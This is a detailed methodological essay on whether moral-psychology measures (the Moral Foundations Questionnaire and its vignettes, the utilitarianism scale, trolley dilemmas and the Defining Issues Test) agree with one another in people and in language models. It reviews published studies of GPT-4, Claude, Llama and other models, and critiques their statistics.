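People who say that loyalty matters to them also tend to judge disloyal acts more harshly. The psychologists who developed the vignettes checked this in 2015. They had 510 Americans aged 18 to 40 rate all 132 vignettes and fill in the MFQ, some before the vignettes and others after. They recruited equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and dropped 94 people who failed one of the MFQ's two unscored items.

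They then used regression to predict each vignette score from all five MFQ scores at once, which estimates how much each MFQ score adds when the others are held fixed. The matching MFQ score was always the strongest predictor. For example, loyalty scores predicted ratings of the loyalty vignettes better than care or purity scores did. The standardized coefficients ranged from 0.24 to 0.47. With a coefficient of 0.47, people who are one standard deviation higher on the MFQ score are typically 0.47 standard deviations higher on the vignettes, if their other MFQ scores are the same. In some cases, the sample was too small to rule out that the matching score's lead over the others was due to chance.

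*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports R-squared values of 0.17 to 0.38 for these data, depending on the foundation. R-squared is the share of the variation in one score that a set of predictors accounts for. The correlation between a foundation's questionnaire and vignette scores can't be larger than the square root of R-squared, so even in people it is at most about 0.41 for the worst-predicted vignettes and 0.62 for the best-predicted.

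Noise explains some of the shortfall, but with the reliabilities found in human studies, the highest possible correlation would still be about 0.80. The tests also differ in content. In the 2015 sample, conservatives scored lower than liberals on MFQ fairness but rated the fairness vignettes about the same as liberals did, presumably because those vignettes are about cheating rather than equality.

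Some tests of the moral foundations agree much less than this. The same people took the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head. When the researchers predicted scores on this scale from the MFQ, the coefficients for matching foundations were only 0.05 to 0.26, and only three of the five were statistically significant. The researchers called this moderate correspondence between the two scales.

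### GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and the charge of hypocrisy

Early studies of language models mostly used the MFQ alone. For example, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) asked several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each item 50 times and scored the most common answer. Nunes and colleagues added the vignettes because a model might endorse a principle in the abstract but ignore it in particular cases.

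They planned to test four leading models of the time but could include only two, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama 2 gave such wordy answers that the conversation exceeded its length limit, and Gemini Pro produced only three usable responses out of 200. Newer models have long since replaced the two that were tested, so the results don't describe current models.

Each run was a single conversation. The researchers first told the model that it was an artificial intelligence responding to psychological scales and should answer only with numbers. The model then completed the whole MFQ and 68 vignettes, a subset that had worked with both American and Brazilian respondents. Each model did 100 runs with the MFQ first and 100 with the vignettes first. The researchers shuffled the items within each test and discarded any run with a missing answer or a number outside the scale.

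They list 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. The GPT-4 figure seems to include seven runs that they later dropped because GPT-4 failed the unscored item about doing good. The adjusted R-squared values in their regression table are consistent with 182 runs.

Nunes and colleagues treated each run as one participant and repeated the 2015 regressions.

| Respondents | Mean alpha, MFQ | Mean alpha, vignettes | R-squared, vignettes predicted from MFQ |
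|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Runs of GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Runs of Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

The alphas are respectable except for Claude's on the MFQ, and Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models were about as consistent within each test as people are. But they found almost no convergent validity, meaning that a model's MFQ score for a foundation rarely predicted its score on the vignettes for that foundation. They split the care vignettes into emotional and physical harm, which gives six coefficients for each model. Only two of the twelve were significant at the 5% level, loyalty for GPT-4 and purity for Claude. Claude's purity score also predicted all the other vignette scores, and it predicted loyalty and liberty better than it predicted purity.

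They call this result hypocrisy, which they define as giving an answer that conflicts with an abstract value the respondent has endorsed. Their example is Alex, who says that fairness is highly relevant to right and wrong, then rates copying in an exam and taking a shortcut in a marathon as not at all wrong. They grant that the definition is partly a stipulation and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for what a model does. But they argue that a model which declares values and doesn't apply them isn't properly aligned with those values, whatever they are. To explain the result, they suggest that the models may have learned which answers go with questionnaire items and which go with vignettes, without having a concept of loyalty or fairness that connects the two.

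### Why a steady model fails the test

Alex's answers conflict because one is high and the other is low. The regressions instead test whether the two scores rise and fall together from run to run.

Suppose that in every run, a model gives the top answer to every MFQ care item and rates every care vignette "extremely wrong". By the definition above, this model isn't a hypocrite about care, but because its scores never change, the regression can't detect any relation between them. Now suppose a second model always rates fairness as very important and cheating as trivial, but the two scores rise and fall together slightly from run to run. This model is as hypocritical as Alex, and its R-squared could be close to 1.

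Claude 2.1 behaved much like the first model, at least on the MFQ. Nunes and colleagues report that when the MFQ came first, Claude's answer to each of the 30 items was the same in every run. When the vignettes came first, this was still true of half the items. The MFQ-first order supplied 99 of the 158 valid runs, so in nearly two-thirds of the data the MFQ scores did not vary and could not predict anything. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they analysed each order separately, but no other result was possible for Claude in the MFQ-first order.

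Claude's low alpha on the MFQ has the same cause, as the researchers recognise. Alpha is high across runs when the runs that score high on one item also score high on the others. An item that gets the same answer in every run can't contribute to this. Claude's answers barely varied between runs, so its alpha was only 0.46, the lowest in the table.

The only correlation found for Claude, between MFQ purity and all the vignette scores, may come from combining the two orders. If Claude gave slightly higher purity answers and slightly harsher vignette ratings in one order than in the other, the combined data would show a correlation even if there were none within either order. That would also explain why purity predicted all the vignette scores instead of just the purity ones. This is a guess, but it fits the small amount of variation in the MFQ answers.

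The criticism is weaker for GPT-4, because its MFQ answers did vary and 182 runs would almost certainly have revealed a relation as strong as the weakest one found in people. GPT-4's average R-squared was 0.04, while five random predictors would give an average of about 0.03. So whatever made some runs score higher than others on one test mostly didn't affect their scores on the other, even within the same conversation.

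It isn't clear that this "whatever" was a moral value. Earlier ratings stay in context, so a run that happens to start with severe ratings may continue with them. This would raise alpha within a test without reflecting anything lasting. GPT-4's alphas on the MFQ were also clearly lower when the vignettes came first, which suggests the consistency depended on the context. The amount of variation also depended partly on temperature, which the researchers set to 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude after what they call "unsystematic preliminary testings".

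Nunes and colleagues argue that runs can be treated as participants because people use chatbots in separate conversations. This argument has some merit, since a user might reasonably expect a chatbot that has just stressed the importance of loyalty to judge disloyalty more harshly later in the same conversation. But how much this matters depends on the size of the differences between conversations. If GPT-4's average loyalty rating is 3.4 in one conversation and 3.6 in another, few users would care whether it also rated disloyal acts more harshly in the second.

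Their data better support another of their conclusions, that models shouldn't replace people in surveys. Someone who uses 200 runs of GPT-4 as 200 simulated respondents wants the scores to correlate as they do in people, and here they didn't. For that purpose, a run is the right unit of analysis, and Claude's constant answers are a defect in the sample.

Testing the hypocrisy charge requires comparing how high models and people score on each test. The charge would have some support if, for example, Claude's loyalty score were higher than most people's on the MFQ and lower than most people's on the vignettes. Nunes and colleagues could make this comparison with the human data they obtained from the 2015 study. The regressions can't replace it, and with only two models, they also can't show whether the tests rank models alike. Ye and colleagues cite the Nunes study for a more modest point,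 that scores on moral tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

### Five models and two scoring rules

*MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave versions of both tests to five models, also older ones: LLaMA-2, Zephyr, Gemma 1.1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With five models, we can at least check whether the two tests rank them in the same order, but the scores don't measure how much weight a model gives each foundation.

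In the first half of the benchmark, the model can only agree or disagree with each item. If $H$ is the average human rating of the item on a scale from 0 to 5, the model's score is

$$L = \begin{cases} H & \text{if it agrees} \\ 5 - H & \text{if it disagrees} \end{cases}$$

The score is therefore higher when the model takes the side the average person leans towards. One of the MFQ's purity items is the statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. Ji and colleagues give its human average as 2.15. By their formula, a model that agrees gets 2.15 points for sanctity, their name for purity, and a model that disagrees gets 2.85, so rejecting this purity principle leads to a higher purity score.

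In the second half, the model receives two items and chooses the more moral one. It gets a point if it picks the one with the higher average human rating, so this half also measures similarity to people. Ji and colleagues ran everything five times and averaged the results.

The two formats rank the models very differently, even when both use MFQ items.

| Model | MFQ, agree or disagree | Rank | MFQ, choose from a pair | Rank |
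|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 58.5 | 1 | 8.0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 56.6 | 2 | 9.8 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7 | 3 | 12.4 | 1 |
| Zephyr | 54.2 | 4 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 49.9 | 5 | 9.6 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two formats is −0.2, which establishes little because it is based on only five models (95% interval about −0.92 to 0.83). Still, LLaMA-2 went from first to last even though the questionnaire was the same. Ji and colleagues suspect that some models have learned to recognise moral keywords without understanding the principles behind them. They may be right, but the pairs format also requires a model to identify which of two principles people endorse more strongly, and a model with firm moral views could still fail to do that.

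Model rankings on the vignettes only partly match those on the MFQ. In the agree-or-disagree format, GPT-4 came first on the vignettes with 52.8 and LLaMA-2 second with 51.4, the reverse of their order on the MFQ. Zephyr scored below both on each test. In the pairs format, GPT-3.5 came first on both tests, but LLaMA-2, which was last on the MFQ, scored 13.2 on the vignettes, well above Gemma (10.8) and Zephyr (10.4). Ji and colleagues write that Gemma consistently did worst on pairs, but in their results two models scored lower than Gemma on the MFQ and at least one did on the vignettes.

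The scores for individual foundations don't settle whether the two tests agree. In the agree-or-disagree format, LLaMA-2 had the highest MFQ care score of the five models, 13.2, and Zephyr had the lowest, 9.9. On the care vignettes they were nearly equal, at 7.5 and 7.6. For purity, LLaMA-2 scored higher than Zephyr on both tests, 11.1 to 9.7 on the MFQ and 9.9 to 6.9 on the vignettes. The tests may agree about purity and disagree about care, but chance could also produce this pattern. Because a change of response format can move a model from best to worst, a different order on the vignettes is weak evidence that the two tests measure different values.

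### The vignettes on 21 models

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) kept the original five-point scale and tested many more models. The main list has 21 models from six developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to early-2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, though an appendix on the statistics mentions only 16. The models rated one vignette at a time, with no memory of the others. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers per vignette. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he instead weighted the three most likely answers by the probabilities the model gave them.

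He then subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the models' ratings. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. This pattern is typical of liberal American respondents. The gap was largest for loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated especially low. Newer and more capable models were generally further from the human average than older and smaller ones.

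This study has no MFQ scores, so it can't show whether the two tests agree. It does show that models differ on the vignettes, which is necessary for scores on the two tests to correlate. Kirgis also compared the foundations with each other and found that loyalty, authority and purity were correlated, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that care and fairness correlate, but they had no strong relation. Care was instead strongly related to purity and authority. Kirgis thinks this is because all the developers train their models to avoid harmful output.

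Another possible reason is that some models are harsher about everything, similar to the habit of giving high numbers that Kriegmair and Wulff found in ratings of words. We can check this with the control vignettes, which describe odd but harmless acts. Most models rated these acts at about zero, but the models from Meta and xAI rated them at least as harshly as people did. People's average rating was only 0.2 out of 4, so this is weak evidence that those models are harsher in general. If they are also harsher on the other vignettes, that would raise the correlations between all the foundations.

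According to Nunes and colleagues, the GPT-3 models in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* tended to answer the MFQ like conservatives, while Kirgis's models rated the vignettes more like liberals. But the two studies tested different models several years apart, and Kirgis found that older models were closer to the average person. A change in the models therefore explains the contrast at least as well as a difference between the tests, such as the MFQ's use of abstract principles and the vignettes' use of concrete cases.

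Shao and colleagues' MFQ results are closer in time to Kirgis's, and at least one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is in both studies. Their nine models scored high on care and fairness and low on purity, which looks like Kirgis's pattern. But their purity scores were low relative to the middle of the scale, and the average moderate American also scores below the middle. Kirgis's models scored lower than the average person. The two findings are compatible, but the MFQ results don't show whether models care less about purity than people do.

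The comparison is even harder for loyalty. Models differ most from people on the loyalty vignettes, and loyalty is also the foundation for which Shao and colleagues most often failed to get a valid MFQ answer. Kirgis suggests that loyalty in the vignettes often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model might excuse him because what he says is true. If so, the loyalty vignettes partly measure how much a model values honesty, and their scores could differ from scores on MFQ items such as the one about pride in one's country. Kirgis presents this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

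A more direct test would be to give the MFQ to the same 21 models, with its original response scale, and correlate the two scores for each foundation. Even this test might miss a relation as strong as the one in people. With 21 independent models, the interval would exclude zero a little less than half the time if the true correlation were 0.41, and nearly nine times in ten if it were 0.62. The real chances would be lower, because Kirgis found that models from the same developer tend to give similar ratings.

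## Do utilitarianism scales agree with sacrificial dilemmas?

Psychologists have often called people utilitarian if they would push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. But someone who doesn't much mind hurting people might push him too, and the dilemma doesn't test other parts of utilitarianism, such as giving spare money to strangers who need it more.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), which introduced the OUS, Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues argued that sacrificial dilemmas only reveal attitudes to instrumental harm and leave out impartial beneficence, the impartial concern for everyone's welfare. They found that the two attitudes were largely independent in the general public. People high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern, while people high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and more signs of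 psychopathy. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated, as we would expect of people who accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole.

On this account, respondents who endorse more sacrifices should score higher on instrumental harm, but not necessarily on impartial beneficence. A model can therefore score high on one and low on the other without being inconsistent.

### What the items ask

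Some instrumental harm items match the dilemmas more closely than others. One OUS item is the claim that it is right to harm an innocent person as a necessary means of helping several others, which is what happens on the footbridge. Another is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more lives. This is closer to the other well-known trolley case, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track and kills one person there. That death is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. Many people would pull the lever but not push the man, and they should agree with the second item and disagree with the first. The remaining two items, about torturing an innocent person to find a bomb and about a short period of political oppression, do not resemble trolley cases.

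The items also use different moral terms, describing harm as right, permissible, necessary, or something that should be done. A respondent can consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible without agreeing with utilitarians that it is required.

All the studies of models below used English versions of the items. In 2024, Oshiro and colleagues published a study of the scale's structure in 15 languages, which bears on whether the two subscales stay separate in translation.

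### Fifteen models on the utilitarianism scale

Fraser and colleagues gave their modified OUS to Delphi in 2022, but that system is now only of historical interest. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) made the first large comparison. The 15 models it tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024 and are also old now.

The original scale labels only three of its seven points, so Marraffini and colleagues wrote six versions of the instructions that list every option. Some versions use numbers and others words, and four of the six reverse the order of the options, the meaning of the numbers or both. Each model rated every statement ten times per version, reasoning before each rating, for a total of 540 answers per model. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 subscale averages because the model kept switching between agreement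 and disagreement.

They compared the rest with the averages of Kahane's 282 lay respondents, which were 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. (A Latin American study of 15,420 people found similar values, 3.88 and 3.38.) Ten of 14 models scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence, and 9 of 11 scored significantly lower on instrumental harm. The significance tests treat repeated answers from one model as independent, which overstates the certainty of the differences, but many of the differences are large. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 5.82 on impartial beneficence and 1.65 on instrumental harm.

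The paper calls this combination "artificial moral criteria" that match neither ordinary people nor any moral theory. But the high impartial beneficence scores come mostly from smaller models. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost exactly the human average, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below average, at about 3.1.

Model size also affects the other subscale. The first number in each table cell is impartial beneficence and the second is instrumental harm. Asterisks mark averages that the researchers considered too inconsistent to interpret.

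| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon (7B, 40B) | 5.84, 3.89* | 4.27*, 2.91* |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 5.49, 2.69* | 4.01, 2.02 |
| Mistral (7B, 8x7B) | 5.58, 3.22 | 4.21, 2.11 |
| Yi (6B, 34B) | 5.37, 3.72 | 4.63, 2.80* |

In all four families, the smaller model agreed more with both kinds of statement. It seems more likely that small models tend to agree more with any statement than that they are more utilitarian in every respect. This tendency would make them look more utilitarian on the OUS, because agreement is the utilitarian answer on all nine items. Reversing the options cancels a preference for high numbers or for the first option, but not a tendency to agree.

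The habit could also create a correlation between the subscales. Across the 11 models with usable averages on both, the correlation is 0.30 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.76). This is compatible with both the independence found in the general public and the close association found in philosophers.

A general tendency to agree can't explain why the same model scores so much higher on one subscale than on the other. People's averages on the two subscales differ by only 0.34 points. The gap was larger for every model except Claude 3 Opus, usually between 1.5 and 3 points. This is the benchmark's most convincing result, although refusals might account for part of it. The researchers had GPT-3.5 extract each rating and record a 0 if the model declined to answer, and they write that the averages use all 540 answers. If the zeros went into the averages, every refusal counted as stronger disagreement than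 "strongly disagree". That could widen the gap, because a model seems more likely to refuse a question about torture than one about charity.

Marraffini and colleagues checked their findings with a second set of items. GPT-4 wrote new statements in the style of the OUS, three experts on utilitarianism rated them, and 90 remained after corrections. Across the nine models that took both sets, the published average scores correlate at 0.96 for instrumental harm and 0.85 for impartial beneficence. This is good evidence that the original scores don't depend on a few odd statements, but weak evidence of validity, because the new items copy the old ones in style and use the same response options. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum from reliability to validity, this comparison is close to the reliability end. The benchmark includes no sacrificial dilemmas.

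### The lever and the footbridge

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, whether to pull the lever and whether to push the man. GPT-4o answered yes to the lever 41.5% of the time and never to the push, while o1-mini answered yes to the lever 99.2% of the time and to the push 40.1% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues suggested that models might become more utilitarian as they get better at reasoning.

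Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, two of which (o3-mini and o3) are reasoning models. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced them. He also varied the wording of the prompt. The original names the trolley problem without describing it and asks "Should I pull the lever?" One variant describes the situation in full. Another keeps the name but asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, from 100 requests per cell.

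| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the lever dilemma, the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappears when the prompt describes the case or asks about permissibility. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time, mainly because 69% of its answers refused or didn't commit, and only 17% were a clear no.

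On the footbridge dilemma, the ranking of the models changes with the wording of the prompt, except that GPT-4o is always at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini is tied for last when the prompt describes the case and comes first by a wide margin when asked about permissibility. Himmelreich, citing Campbell and Fiske, treats the wordings as different attempts to measure one disposition. But "should I push him?" and "is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, and a model that answers no to the first and yes to the second could consistently hold that pushing is allowed but not advisable. This difference can't explain why describing the footbridge in full raised o3-mini from 2% to 71%, because the prompts with and without the full description both ask whether the user should push.

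Refusals explain part of that jump. In a larger run of 1,000 requests with the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 88.5% of the time, answered no 8.1% of the time and answered yes 3.4% of the time. Its endorsement rate is 3.4% if we count refusals as rejections of the sacrifice. If we exclude refusals, the rate is about 30%, still well below the 71% it reached when the prompt described the case. A researcher correlating dilemma choices with OUS scores would have to pick one of these rates, and the choice could easily change o3-mini's rank among the models.

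Himmelreich argues that a refusal isn't a moral judgement, and he has some evidence. Given the same prompt, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. He suspects that OpenAI changed a filter outside the model. In the earlier study, o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real emergency 28 times and directed the user to mental health services. A score based on such answers partly measures whether a model treats the dilemma as real.

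One of the controls also casts doubt on GPT-4o-mini's seemingly decisive support for pulling the lever. The model said yes to pulling it every time in all but one of the other versions, and 88% of the time in that one, where "no" came first. But when the prompt asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and spelled out what each answer would mean, it chose "yes, don't pull the lever" 91% of the time. So on the lever, it mostly says yes whether that means pulling it or not. It doesn't say yes to everything, since it almost always rejected the push when asked what the user should do.

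The near-unanimous support for the lever is compatible with the low instrumental harm scores in the benchmark. The two studies share no models, but this would be true even if they had tested the same ones. Most people would also pull the lever, yet their average instrumental harm score is below the middle of the scale. Pulling a lever to divert a trolley is easier to accept than torture or political oppression.

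### Six models that took both tests

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* is mainly about what happens when copies of a model discuss a dilemma together. As a baseline, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) first asked six models to answer alone. For each of 32 "personal" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one individual to benefit others, each model wrote an argument and then gave a rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They repeated this ten times.

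QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had the highest average, 3.56, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest, 2.66. Gemma 3 was second, and Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were too close to each other to rank. In the study's statistical model, the odds that QwQ's rating of a dilemma exceeds any given point on the scale are about eight times GPT-4.1's. But even QwQ, the most utilitarian of the models, rated the typical sacrifice as somewhat unacceptable.

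This baseline has two weaknesses as a measure of utilitarianism. Since the comparison covers only ratings of personal dilemmas, a model that gives higher ratings in general would also look more utilitarian. And accepting harm doesn't always mean sacrificing one person for others. In one scenario from the study, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent brings him one. The chosen child would die either way, so someone who firmly opposes sacrificing one person for others might still find the parent's choice acceptable.

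The same six models also took the OUS individually, so Keshmirian and colleagues have the data to compare the scale with the dilemmas directly. However, they report only how OUS ratings changed when the models discussed the statements in groups, not each model's average when it answered alone. With six models, the correlation would have to be above 0.81 for its confidence interval to exclude zero, but even a rough estimate would be more than the other studies can provide.

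If two tests measure the same construct, anything that raises scores on one should raise scores on the other. After discussion in pairs or threes, all six models rated personal sacrifices as more acceptable. According to the published estimates, instrumental harm ratings rose significantly in five of the six, but impartial beneficence ratings did not rise significantly in any model and fell significantly in three.

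That appears to match what Kahane's account predicts, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. The text reports a significant overall increase in impartial beneficence, and the abstract says that groups of some models became more impartial. Either the published signs or the description must be wrong, so this result is weak evidence. Qwen3 is also an exception, since it had the second-largest rise on the dilemmas but no significant change on instrumental harm.

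Human readers also judged how strongly a sample of the models' arguments supported a utilitarian approach, to test whether the models' ratings reflect utilitarian thinking. Their judgements correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings on personal dilemmas. The correlation was −0.39 for instrumental harm statements, but it came from only six arguments, so it is weak evidence against the ratings.

### Swapping one test for the other

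In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) used moral tests to influence models' answers rather than to score the models. They put filled-in questionnaires into the prompt, told the model that these answers described its own moral orientation, and then asked for its opinion on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which has an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). They tested twelve models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.2.

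The researchers ran each questionnaire twice, once with answers that endorse the value and once with answers that reject it, and measured how far the model's politics moved between the two. For utilitarianism, they used six dilemmas based on historical events and six of the nine OUS statements. If these two sources express the same idea, they should move a model's politics in the same way. The table shows the average movement, with positive numbers indicating movement towards the economic right or the authoritarian end.

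| Assigned answers endorse | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian dilemmas | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| OUS statements | 1.05 | 4.01 |
| MFQ purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |
| MFQ loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| MFQ authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| MFQ care | −5.76 | −3.67 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the effect of utilitarianism is largely consistent across the two sources, and both push models towards the right and towards authoritarianism. But discriminant validity matters as well as convergent validity, and the effect of the OUS is closer to that of purity (a distance of 0.9) than to that of the utilitarian dilemmas (2.4). Purity is also closer when the model predicts another person's opinions and when it plays a political strategist courting a voter.

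Endorsing purity has little to do with utilitarianism, so the wording is the likely explanation. The OUS statements in this experiment include one that favours temporary political oppression and one that permits torture. A model that has just read that it approves of political oppression will naturally give more authoritarian answers. The dilemmas concern particular emergencies, such as an overcrowded lifeboat in 1841 or an early test of smallpox immunisation, and imply less about politics in general.

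Three of the six OUS statements are about impartial beneficence and three are about instrumental harm, and the prompt endorses or rejects all six together. The study therefore can't show whether the instrumental harm items alone would have had the same effect as the dilemmas. It also doesn't measure any model's own moral views, because the researchers supplied the answers, so the models it shares with two other studies don't help in comparing the tests. Himmelreich tested the same versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested included the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from this study's follow-up on model size. The other three studies have no models in common, so there are no rankings to compare between them.

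### Concern for outcomes or tolerance of harm

A respondent may endorse a sacrifice because saving five lives matters a great deal to her or because harming one person doesn't bother her much, so even a reliable count of endorsed sacrifices would combine the two. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a method called process dissociation to separate them.

The method pairs each sacrificial dilemma with a version in which the harm does no good overall. For example, pushing the man might only stop an empty trolley from denting a parked car. Concern for outcomes and reluctance to harm both count against pushing in this version, whereas in the original, concern for outcomes favors it.

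Suppose that concern for outcomes decides a respondent's answer with probability $U$. If it doesn't, reluctance to harm decides it with probability $D$, and if neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting the harm are then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm does no good}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harm saves more}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $U$. Dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$.

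Here are two invented models that both endorse 40% of ordinary sacrifices:

| | Rejects harm that does no good | Rejects harm that saves more | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Model Q | 65% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.63 |

An ordinary set of dilemmas would give models P and Q the same utilitarian score. But model P is very reluctant to cause harm and sometimes accepts it when lives are at stake, while model Q hardly responds to outcomes and accepts a lot of pointless harm. A model that rejected every harm in both versions of the dilemmas would have $U = 0$ and $D = 1$.

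This method could make the comparison with the OUS more informative. A model might score low on instrumental harm either because it is reluctant to harm or because it gives little weight to outcomes, and correlating the scores with $D$ and $U$ separately would help distinguish these explanations. Impartial beneficence, if it is related to dilemmas at all, should be related to $U$. The method also identifies a model that rates everything acceptable, because such a model accepts the pointless harms too. Refusals remain a problem, since they still have to be counted as rejections or left out.

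In process dissociation, $D$ could reflect a general preference for inaction, because rejecting the harm in these dilemmas always means doing nothing. Gawronski and colleagues later developed the CNI model, which adds cases where a moral rule calls for action and separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction.

Keshmirian and colleagues gave language models dilemmas written for the CNI model, which estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction. They report how ratings changed for each type of dilemma, but not these three estimates. Across all models, group discussion significantly raised ratings only where acting both produced the best outcome and respected the norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but because the norm also favours acting in those dilemmas, the models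 could equally have become more sensitive to norms or less inclined to do nothing. Separating these possibilities requires comparing all four types of dilemma at once, which is the purpose of the CNI estimates.

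## Does the Defining Issues Test measure the same thing as the other instruments?

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) scores people's reasons for a moral choice, while a sacrificial dilemma scores only the choice. Two people who refuse to push a man off a footbridge get the same score on the dilemma, even if one fears prison and the other believes that nobody may use a person as a tool. There is therefore less reason to expect the DIT to agree with the other instruments than to expect them to agree with each other.

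### Six stages and ten points

The DIT is based on Kohlberg's theory, which has six stages grouped into three levels. The table follows the summary in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows which DIT score each stage contributes to.

| Level | Stage | Main concern | DIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
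| Pre-conventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | None |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | One's own interests, and returning favours | Personal interest |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and good relationships | Personal interest |
| Conventional | 4 | Law, rules and social order | Maintaining norms |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Rights, justice and fair procedures, even against the law | P-score |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Universal ethical principles | P-score |

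Critics have objected that the theory behind the Defining Issues Test (DIT) favours individualistic cultures, is biased by gender, and ignores intuition and emotion. The last objection is Haidt's, and he helped develop the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), so the two tests come from rival accounts of moral judgement.

Kohlberg interviewed people and scored their explanations. James Rest, who developed the DIT, didn't trust people to explain their own thinking. According to the test's home page, the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, each item contains just enough of an argument for someone who already thinks that way to recognise it. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) also replaced Kohlberg's stages with broader "schemas".

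The P-score comes from the last step of the test, in which the respondent ranks the four most important of a story's twelve considerations. The four ranks are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the score is the percentage of these ten points that go to considerations from Stages 5 and 6:

$$P = 10 \times (4s_1 + 3s_2 + 2s_3 + s_4)$$

Here $s_1$ is 1 if the top-ranked consideration is principled and 0 if not, and likewise for the other three ranks. Suppose a respondent ranks a principled consideration first, one about the law second, another principled one third and one about family feeling fourth. She gets 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 points, which is a P-score of 60 for that story. If she swapped her first two choices, the score would be 50. The final P-score is the average over all the stories.

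A respondent who ranked items at random would average 25 on a story with three principled items and 33 on one with four. Tanmay and colleagues give typical human scores of about 20 for junior high school pupils, 30 for senior high school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students.

The ranking divides a fixed ten points among the considerations, so a habit of giving high ratings doesn't raise a respondent's score. On the MFQ, the same habit could produce high scores on all five foundations. But when ranking, a respondent may choose items by their position in the list.

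### Reasons, politics and verbal skill

Tests of different constructs don't have to agree, but theory can still predict a relation between them. Someone who thinks the law matters most in these stories should probably also score high on MFQ authority, and she will have fewer points left for principled considerations. We might therefore expect the P-score to correlate negatively with authority. A relation between the P-score and the moral foundations vignettes seems less likely. Rest and colleagues consider Kohlberg's approach most useful for "macromorality", which concerns the institutions and rules of society. Most of the vignettes are about what they call "micromorality", which concerns dealings between particular people.

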